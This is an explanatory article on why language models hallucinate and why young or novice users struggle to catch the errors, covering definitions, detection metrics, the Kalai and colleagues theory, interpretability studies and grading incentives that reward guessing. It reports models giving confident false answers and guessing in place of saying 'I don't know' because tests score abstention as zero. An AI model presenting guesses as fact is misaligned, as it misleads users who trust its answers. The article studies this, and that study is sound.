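# Hallucinations in large language models and why young or inexperienced users struggle to detect them

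## What is a hallucination, and what does it mean to detect one?

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to answer questions, summarise documents and draft essays. Much of what the models produce is correct, and the mistakes are written in the same fluent, assured prose as the rest.

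*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes a small test. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and, separately, for his birthday. It gave three different titles and three dates, all of them wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that post, also gives three wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation, but attributes one each to ChatGPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. ChatGPT's title was "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which it dated to 2002. DeepSeek's answer listed Harvard and 2005, and Llama's listed MIT and 2007. Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001. The researchers also asked DeepSeek for his birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew the date. In three attempts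 it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

All three titles sound plausible for a computer scientist's dissertation. Kalai would see at once that they are wrong, but a student compiling a bibliography would have no reason to check them.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are whole words or parts of words. A model might split "unforgettable" into "un", "forget" and "table". To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

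The model starts from text called the prompt. This includes the user's question and often a good deal that the user never sees, such as the chatbot company's standing instructions. Text from any documents the user attaches or web searches the chatbot runs also goes into the prompt. None of the three models that produced the dissertation titles had searched the web.

Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The text isn't labeled to show which sentences are true. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of answers, and tasks that a computer can grade. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to the statistics of the first stage and the grading practices that shape the second.

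### What counts as a hallucination

The definition at the top has three conditions. The statement must be plausible, which excludes gibberish. It must also be false or unsupported. A precise-looking statistic that nobody can trace to a source counts as unsupported, even if it happens to be close to the truth. Finally, the model must present the statement as fact, so an invented king in a short story the user asked for is not a hallucination. An abstention, meaning an answer such as "I don't know", is not a hallucination either.

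Researchers do not share one definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest grouped confident mistakes with answers worded as uncertain. The team then surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 said the two should be kept separate and 4 said their own work had done so.

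For anyone trying to catch false answers, the paper is right to distinguish hedged errors from confident ones, but its practice of counting them as the same failure is unhelpful. Readers have a cue to check "I'm not sure, but it may have been 2002", but not "The dissertation, completed in 2002, is entitled..." A hallucination rate that combines the two is a poor measure of how often users will meet confident errors, which are the dangerous kind.

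### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the document

Researchers commonly classify hallucinations by what they contradict. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the usual terms, "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with facts about the world and "faithfulness hallucination" for output that conflicts with the text or instructions in the prompt.

The dissertation titles are factuality hallucinations. So is "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), because no such animal existed. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes how such errors led to a $5,000 fine for lawyers who filed legal research citing non-existent cases they believed were real.

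The same taxonomy's example of a faithfulness hallucination is a hypothetical summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the regulator approved it in 2019. Faithfulness hallucinations can also occur with short prompts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although counting the letters in the question gives the correct answer, 1.

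A chatbot's answer can be factually wrong, unfaithful to its source, or both. Suppose a pupil pastes in an article that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the chatbot's summary puts it in Paris. The summary is factually correct but unfaithful to the article. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether the pupil wanted the facts or to know what the article claimed.

(A second pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", cuts up the same ground slightly differently. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt. Extrinsic ones add something that the prompt neither supports nor refutes, or, in other papers, something that the training data does not support. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) prefers this pair, on the grounds that "factuality" and "faithfulness" mix up where an error came from with the standard for judging it.)

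The division matters here because readers need different things to catch the two errors. Anyone who has the Ebola article and is willing to reread it can catch the bad summary without medical knowledge. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) says that automatic checkers, too, often find contradictions with the source more easily, because the source is available for comparison. But nothing in the prompt shows that the Parisian Tiger is wrong, so a reader has to know some zoology or look it up to reject it.

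### Lies, copied errors and outdated facts

Three other sorts of false statement look the same on the screen and have different origins.

On the traditional account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. If a shop instructs its chatbot to tell customers that a sold-out heater is in stock, the shop is lying to them. If the chatbot produces the same sentence with no such instruction and no stock list, the sentence is a hallucination. Philosophers disagree about whether a model has anything like the beliefs and intentions it would need to tell a lie of its own.

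Copied errors start with human writers. Many web pages repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and a model trained on those pages may repeat it too. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) points out that models take in inaccuracies and fiction during training and have no explicit mechanism for telling them from the truth. When a model copies a myth, it reproduces its source correctly, but the source is wrong. Kalai and colleagues note a common rival definition of a hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt, which would exclude a copied myth. Cleaning up the training text would help with copied errors but would not eliminate hallucinations, since Kalai and colleagues predict that errors would appear even if every training sentence were true.

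A model's training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff. A model whose text ends in June may still name a football manager whom the club sacked in August. Because outdated answers like this were once correct, *The Map of Misbelief* treats events after the cutoff separately from hallucination. But a model can also make up answers about those events. If someone asks the same model for the score of a match in September and it answers "2–1", it has invented the score, since its training text contained no report of the match. Kim and colleagues count confident answers of this sort as hallucinations.

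Developers need these distinctions because each problem has a different fix. A user who is given the wrong name for a manager usually can't tell which problem caused the error. Many tests of human detection also measure only whether a person rejected a false statement, regardless of its source.

### The quarrel over the name

The term "hallucination" came to language models from computer vision research, according to *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026). Taken literally, it means perceiving something that isn't there, but a language model answering a question about a dissertation isn't perceiving anything. Kalai and colleagues keep the word while granting that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". In people, hallucinating is also a departure from normal functioning, whereas a language model produces true and false sentences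 by the same process. The word may therefore leave users with the idea that a model looks things up properly and only occasionally malfunctions.

The US standards agency NIST, in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, prefers the term "confabulation". It notes complaints that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human characteristics to software. But "confabulation" also describes human behavior. It is the clinical term for when patients with certain kinds of brain damage fill gaps in their memory with false stories, without meaning to deceive. Applied to a model, the term implies that the model lacks some information and fills the gap with something invented.

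That fits the dissertation titles well, but Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't fit every case. Their test is to ask the question again in different words or with different settings, without adding hints. If no version produces the correct answer, the information is probably missing or inaccessible, and they call the error a confabulation. If some version does, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the well-known trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues count both kinds of error as hallucinations.

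The third candidate term is "bullshit". In 2024, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that it describes ChatGPT's output. They use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. They argue that a language model exists to produce convincing text and has no concern for whether the text is true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker means to mislead people about what he is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, and they are sure that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit. This is a much broader claim than the other two terms make, because it covers true answers as well as false ones.

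Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, gives two replies. The first is that bullshit in Frankfurt's sense requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to its truth, but nobody calls that bullshit. This works against the hard version but not the soft version, which never required a motive. The second, better reply is that a model can track truth indirectly without caring about anything, more or less well depending on its training. A compass responds only to a magnetic field and still helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

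The Glasgow philosophers anticipated this. They say a bullshitter can be right more often than chance and still be indifferent to the truth. Both sides therefore accept that the models are often right and that concern for truth isn't the reason. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether "indifferent" describes a speaker's attitude or an instrument's reliability. The second reading is more useful to a user, because it helps to know when a model is likely to be wrong, just as it helps to know that a compass goes wrong near iron.

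The choice of word may still affect behaviour. People who hear "hallucination" may expect errors to be rare, while those who hear "bullshit" may dismiss good answers along with bad ones. Routledge argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) that the "bullshit" rhetoric is counterproductive in education. "Hallucination" is now the established term, and it does little harm as long as readers don't take it to mean that models perceive things.

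### Detection has two sides

Detecting a hallucination means rejecting a false answer by disbelieving it, reporting it, or at least refusing to use it before checking. The skill must also include accepting true answers, since a person who rejects everything would reject every false answer too.

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 20 questions, and 4 of the answers are false. Ana rejects 3 of the false answers and 2 of the true ones. Ben tosses a coin for each answer and rejects the answer on heads, so on average he rejects half of the false answers and half of the true ones. A person's detection rate is the share of false answers they reject, and their false rejection rate is the share of true answers they reject.

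| User | False answers rejected (of 4) | True answers rejected (of 16) | Detection rate | False rejection rate | False answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Ben (coin) | 2 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 75% | 12.5% | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Rejects everything | 4 | 16 | 100% | 100% | none accepted |

Ben's detection rate is 50%, but so is his false rejection rate. The last column shows that a fifth of what he believes is false, the same share as if he had believed everything. For Ana, that share is a fifteenth. The gap between the two rates shows whether a reader can tell true from false, and it is 62.5 percentage points for Ana and zero for Ben.

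The true answers also provide most of the evidence that Ana isn't guessing. Someone tossing a coin would catch at least 3 of the 4 false answers about 31% of the time, so Ana's 75% is weak evidence on its own. But they would reject 2 or fewer of the 16 true answers only about 0.2% of the time.

A single score for correct judgements does not solve the problem either. Ana judges 17 of the 20 answers correctly, or 85%. The user who accepts every answer scores 80% without reading them, because 16 of the 20 are true.

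This matters for judging any remedy. Suppose a warning label makes people who accepted every answer behave like Ben. Their detection rate would rise from zero to 50%, but they would be no better at telling which answers to believe.

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and their accuracy, so 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is useful, but it differs from detection. A user who feels 80% sure of each of 20 answers, 16 of them correct, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which 4 are wrong.

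### Young, new to the subject, or new to AI

"Inexperienced user" can mean a child, a person of any age who knows little about the topic, or someone who has hardly used a chatbot. These meanings are often confused, but a person can be inexperienced in one sense and not another. A 14-year-old who knows a lot about dinosaurs will probably notice if a chatbot wrongly places *Tyrannosaurus* in the Jurassic. Her grandfather, a retired surgeon, may well miss that mistake but catch one about gallstones that she would believe.

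The two of them differ on each question in their prior knowledge, meaning what they already know about the subject before seeing the answer. A novice is someone with little prior knowledge, whatever their age. *ReFACT* (2025), which introduces a test for errors in scientific text, gives a good example of the kind of error novices face: "mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration". The terms are all ones a biology lesson would use, but respiration breaks glucose down, and a reader who hasn't learned that has no reason to doubt the sentence.

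Experience with AI is also distinct from expertise in a subject. NIST observes that people may bring expertise in their own field to an AI system without knowing in detail how such systems work. Without that knowledge, they could overtrust the system, which means relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, or they could be needlessly suspicious of it. Using chatbots often is not the same as understanding them either. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) questioned 63 final-year computer engineering students, and some still thought that the model looks up its answers in a database.

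Youth is the hardest of the three to isolate because it comes with many other differences. Children have had fewer years to learn, so they are novices in more subjects. They may also have less practice at metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which includes judging whether one knows enough to accept an answer. But a teenager may have spent far more hours using chatbots than her teacher has.

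If 12-year-olds catch fewer false answers than adults in a history quiz, that alone is very weak evidence that age matters, because the adults have also studied more history. To separate age from knowledge, researchers would have to pick topics both groups know equally little about, or measure prior knowledge first and compare children with adults who have the same level of knowledge.

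## Why does a model produce facts that nobody stored in it?

Pretraining adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. Whatever the model has learned about France or beekeeping is spread across those numbers rather than stored in a list of facts it can look up. To answer a question, the model uses these parameters to compute which tokens are likely to come next. This computation produces a result even if the training text didn't contain the answer.

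### One token at a time

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens. "Paris" might get 97%, with the other 3% spread over "a", "located", "Lyon" and all the rest. The software running the model then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position. Random drawing is one reason DeepSeek could give three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

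A language model "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts", according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*. If a user queries a database for Kalai's birthday, it returns either a stored record or an empty result, and from an empty result the user learns that the database doesn't have the answer. The closest a language model can come to an empty result is to generate the sentence "I don't know", which it does only if it selects those tokens over the alternatives.

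Some of what happens inside a model resembles recall. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". The team found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". At least part of the answer therefore came from combining two associations, Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin, so the training text need not contain the finished sentence. This ability is much of what makes language models useful, but it also lets them write false sentences that appear nowhere in their training text.

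In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". All three are wrong, and Claude's doesn't fit the letters. But each has the form of a real answer, because people who ask what an acronym stands for usually get a capitalised phrase in reply.

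(Writing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found activity for the rhyme word "rabbit" before the line had begun. Anthropic admits that its researchers had set out to show the opposite.)

### A birthday that nobody wrote down

Suppose a pretrained model is given the words "Marta Lindqvist was born on", where Marta Lindqvist is an invented beekeeper whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text. The model has learned from millions of similar sentences that a date comes next, but nothing favours one date over another. Ignoring leap years, each of the 365 dates gets a probability of about 1/365, or 0.27%, so the date the model writes is wrong about 364 times out of 365. Always choosing the most probable date hardly helps, because it is barely more probable than the others.

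The model's probabilities are right, since a person who knew nothing about Marta should also give each date a 1 in 365 chance. The error arises when the model writes one date and leaves out the other 364. A reader sees the same "14 March" whether the model gave it a probability of 0.27% or 99%. The 2025 version of the paper, from OpenAI, illustrates how strange it would sound to include the probability: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

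A model could avoid the error by declining to answer, but in books and web pages the phrase "was born on" rarely precedes "a date I don't know". Lindsey and colleagues used another obscure name to show that the format of the prompt matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when asked the question as a chat assistant, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him. Post-training had made the model more likely to decline in a chat. This training doesn't always prevent a guess, partly because most tests of models reward guessing over abstaining.

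### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

Kalai and colleagues proved that the birthday problem is one case of a general rule. Their argument compares generating error-free text with taking a quiz in which the player marks each statement valid or invalid. Half the statements in the quiz come from the same source as the training text, which they assume is error-free, and half are errors picked at random.

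Any language model can take this quiz. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold, 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then relates the share of the model's own output that is wrong to the share of quiz items it gets wrong:

error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks valid and the share of real text those statements make up.

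The factor of 2 comes from how the two kinds of quiz mistake turn into false output. The first kind is marking a false statement as valid. Each false statement's share of the quiz is 1 divided by twice the number of false statements, but to clear the threshold, the model must give it at least twice that probability when writing. The second kind is marking true statements as invalid. Suppose these statements make up 30% of real text. They are then 15% of the quiz, since real text fills only half of it. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements, because there are few true statements and each one below the threshold gets only a tiny probability. A 15% quiz error therefore becomes almost 30% false output.

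Marta's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose she was born on 14 March, but no text giving that date reached the training set. The other 364 dates are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and therefore marks every date as invalid. This is wrong for the half of the quiz statements that are true, so the quiz error rate is 50%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

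The result depends on whether δ is small in practice. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model put too much total probability on the statements above the threshold, lowering their probabilities together would improve its predictions, and training keeps making such changes. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which the 2025 paper reproduces, shows that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was much less so.

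The theorem covers only well-calibrated pretrained models. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and neither does a question-and-answer database that is attached to a calculator and declines whatever it doesn't cover. Pretraining would never produce either system because both are useless at predicting text, but both are possible. The claim that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable is therefore wrong for chatbots, and OpenAI itself rejects it because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

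The comparison with a quiz helps predict which errors to expect. A model that has read enough text rarely misspells words, because spelling follows patterns, but it is more likely to get a birthday wrong because no pattern predicts the date. Other errors arise because the model is poorly suited to the pattern. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 had trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter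 by letter and got the right answer.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues can estimate roughly how many errors to expect, using a statistical method of Alan Turing's. A birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, can estimate that the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet on the list, because many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen.

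For birthdays, the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question comes up exactly once with an answer, for instance because the birthday appears in a single obituary. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share mentioned once estimates the share never mentioned in the training text, which even a perfect memoriser has to guess. A perfect memoriser would get the once-mentioned birthdays right.

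The full bound again has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. The third shrinks slowly. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%, one million give about 8%, and 10,000 give no information at all because the correction exceeds the 20%. So the "at least 20%" is what the bound approaches with a very large training set. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, which means nobody can raise the minimum much.

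The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, though it may contain honest statements of ignorance.
- Each answer is random and unrelated to the others, so that knowing one person's birthday says nothing about another's.
- There is one way to write each fact.
- Users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text discusses them.

The last assumption is plainly unrealistic. Kalai and colleagues say that one may expect even higher error rates when it fails, which seems right for users who ask about obscure people more often than the training text does. A user who asks only about celebrities would get fewer errors than the bound suggests. Neither cleaning the training text nor adding more "I don't know" examples to it removes the problem.

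The evidence fits the bound fairly well where it applies. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, and nearly every capital appears many times in the training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in simulations, Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns varied how much of the training set was new material, and hallucinations occurred as the theory predicts. *Innovation* (2026) qualifies the theory by separating whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it must. It also shows that one form of the original 2024 bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen possibilities.

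The singleton account explains hallucinations about facts that never reached the model, but some hallucinations concern facts that did. Models have been notorious for inventing academic references, yet few references should be singletons, meaning facts that appear only once in the training data. A published paper is usually listed in many places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is the cause here, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text.

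### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

A chatbot could avoid many of these errors by detecting when it doesn't have the answer. Researchers have found internal signals that do roughly this, as well as ways those signals fail.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers then looked for patterns of internal activity that appeared for one group and almost never for the other. The "unknown" pattern appeared for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and a non-existent film called "20 Angry Men", while the "known" pattern appeared for the real versions.

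To test whether these signals affected the model's behavior, the team varied their strength. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing the signal made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" signal had a weaker effect on average, but could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The researchers had found both signals in the pretrained model, before it was trained to behave like an assistant, so post-training seems to have adapted existing signals of familiarity to control when the model declines to answer.

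Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its parts. When a person asks a question in a chat, a group of "can't answer" features (patterns of activity that researchers can match to a concept) comes on by default. An unfamiliar name like Michael Batkin leaves them on, and the model declines to answer. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model writes "Basketball". When the team turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some runs chess.

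This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the particular fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which was enough to stop the model from declining, so it produced the most plausible title it could. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined. It also eventually declined to answer the Karpathy question when the team suppressed the "known answer" features. The made-up titles for Kalai's dissertation could have the same explanation, since his name is common in computer science writing and his dissertation's title is not.

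This is the best mechanical account of a hallucination so far, but it covers only one model and a handful of names. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The mechanism has other parts that they haven't found.

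Familiarity is also only a rough proxy for knowledge, and other things affect the model's "I don't know" signal. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking the model to play a child strengthens its "I don't know" feature, even for a question it can answer. A feature for hard problems also affects the signal. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared 64 pairs of questions about real and invented works, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. From these they extracted a direction in the model's activity that raises or lowers its tendency to decline to answer. Part of that direction is shared with other kinds of declining, such as declining ambiguous questions. A developer who turns it up to prevent invented facts may therefore get a model that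 is more reluctant to answer in general.

According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a system that declines whenever a name is unfamiliar will also decline more questions about obscure people and places, including those it could have answered correctly.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model answers even when such a signal is present. They gave ten open models, from five developers, a mixture of questions with and without answers. Before each model wrote anything, they compared its most probable token for starting an answer with its most probable token for starting an abstention. Which of the two was ahead matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. On average, the answer was ahead for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. (Models differ even more on some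 tests. When researchers asked 57 models about invented species of microbe for *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, the share of made-up answers ran from 0.5% to 92%.)

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts pushing towards an answer tend to sit in earlier layers, while most of the push towards abstaining comes in the last fifth of the stack, when it is often too weak to reverse the outcome. Even when the team amplified the abstaining parts a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. Yet a small program could use the activity of these parts to decide whether to answer or abstain. It was correct 81% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the models' own preference, and it wrongly declined fewer questions.

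This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining is the default and familiarity cancels it, while in these ten models the signal to answer comes first and the signal to decline comes late. The studies used different methods and different kinds of models. Haiku is a commercial assistant that Anthropic had trained to decline, while the ten open models are small and their training varied. Both studies describe two signals that compete, and in both the wrong one can win. That shared conclusion is better supported than either study's account of how the signals interact, which hasn't been shown to hold for every model.

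Even if a model could perfectly recognize what was familiar to it, it could still be wrong about what was true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, and much less whether the output is true. In the Karpathy answer, the model drew on real associations between a researcher, a field and a famous paper, but still produced a false sentence.

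### Misstating a fact that the model can state correctly

All the errors so far involve missing knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for errors on questions that a model can answer. They put thousands of trivia questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma and Mistral) and collected six answers to each. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Few questions fell in between. About 66% of the facts counted as known on one set of questions, and about 31% on a harder set.

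The team then asked the known questions again with different wording around them. Some versions told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant user, and others were ordinary requests for help. Roughly 4% to 14% of the answers that had been right six times out of six were now wrong. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt also told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

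These errors do seem to differ from those caused by ignorance. The researchers nudged the models' internal activity towards the pattern typical of correct answers, which adds no new information. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. Kim and colleagues use the same distinction to separate confabulations from semantic illusions.

Simhi and colleagues also ask how certain the model was. They measure certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how closely repeated answers agree in meaning. Combining this with the first question gives four kinds of error.

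| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model can give the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model can't give the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Marta's birthday belongs in the bottom right, since the model spreads its probability over hundreds of dates. The top left is the worrying one, because 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The cut-off for "high" was strict, so a generous definition doesn't explain the result. The confident errors also recurred across different wordings more often than other errors did, so they aren't random noise.

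Confident errors are uncommon as a share of all answers. Mistral made roughly 9 per 1,000 known facts on the easier questions and 36 on the harder ones. The models are also small, although Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version gave similar results to its 9-billion one. The finding matters mainly because it shows that developers can't remove all hallucinations by having a model abstain whenever its probabilities are spread out. That would catch the birthday guesses but miss the confident errors. The post-trained versions of the models were worse in this respect. The most certain fifth of Mistral's errors had a certainty of at least about 0.5 in the pretrained model and about 0.9 in the assistant.

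Once a model has written a wrong answer, later tokens have to fit it. Simhi and colleagues cite earlier research on "snowballing", in which a model follows a first false statement with an increasingly elaborate false explanation. A user who asks the model to explain why Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox may therefore get a well-written explanation of a false claim.

### What changes when a model can search the web

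A chatbot with web search sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the results to the prompt. Suppose one of the pages reads "Marta Lindqvist (born 14 March 1961) keeps bees near Uppsala". The model still gives a probability to every token, but that sentence makes "14 March" far more probable than any other date. Search greatly improves answers about facts that were missing from the training text, and it also helps with events after the knowledge cutoff.

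A model that can search still writes in the same way, however, and can still fail. The search may find nothing, or only a page about a different Marta Lindqvist. The probabilities then spread out again, and the model again tends to guess. Some questions have no answer anywhere on the web, which is one of OpenAI's reasons for saying that accuracy will never reach 100%. Searching also doesn't prevent errors such as miscounting letters, where the question already contains all the information the model needs.

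A harder case arises when a document looks as if it should contain the answer but doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two of their three sets of questions. One paired passages with questions they don't answer, and the other removed a document needed to complete a chain of reasoning. The models could have replied that the text was insufficient, but in a good share of cases they answered anyway.

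The same thing happens in practical work. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* reviews software that pulls details such as sample sizes out of medical papers. In the studies it covers, which run up to 2024, language models made up numbers of participants. Models trained further on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, invented trial details when given a paper that didn't report a trial. A medical paper usually gives a number of participants, just as "was born on" usually leads to a date, so a number is still the most plausible continuation when the paper doesn't include one.

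Search gives the reader a source to check. A link next to a sentence shows which page the software retrieved, but it doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence. Older extraction programs typically copied an exact string from the paper, so a researcher could find it again. A language model generates new text instead, and according to the review, users can't locate where in the document the answer came from. Someone who wants to confirm that a trial had 240 participants may have to read the paper to find out whether it gives a number.

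## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a guess at Marta Lindqvist's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores 0.0027 points more on average than "I don't know".

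Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. If there are finitely many possible answers and one is right, at least one has some chance of earning the point, and abstaining has none. They also checked how ten influential tests treat abstentions, and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can score higher than "I don't know" there too.

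Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up selecting for guessing when they use test scores to choose data, methods and models. This is plausible, but the evidence they give is a count of grading rules, not a study of how developers make choices. Grading affects a model more directly in the part of post-training that uses automatically graded tasks, where the grade is the training signal and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a known answer.

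### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

In September 2025, OpenAI illustrated this by publishing a comparison of two of its own small models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Both models are now old, so the figures are not a guide to current error rates.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

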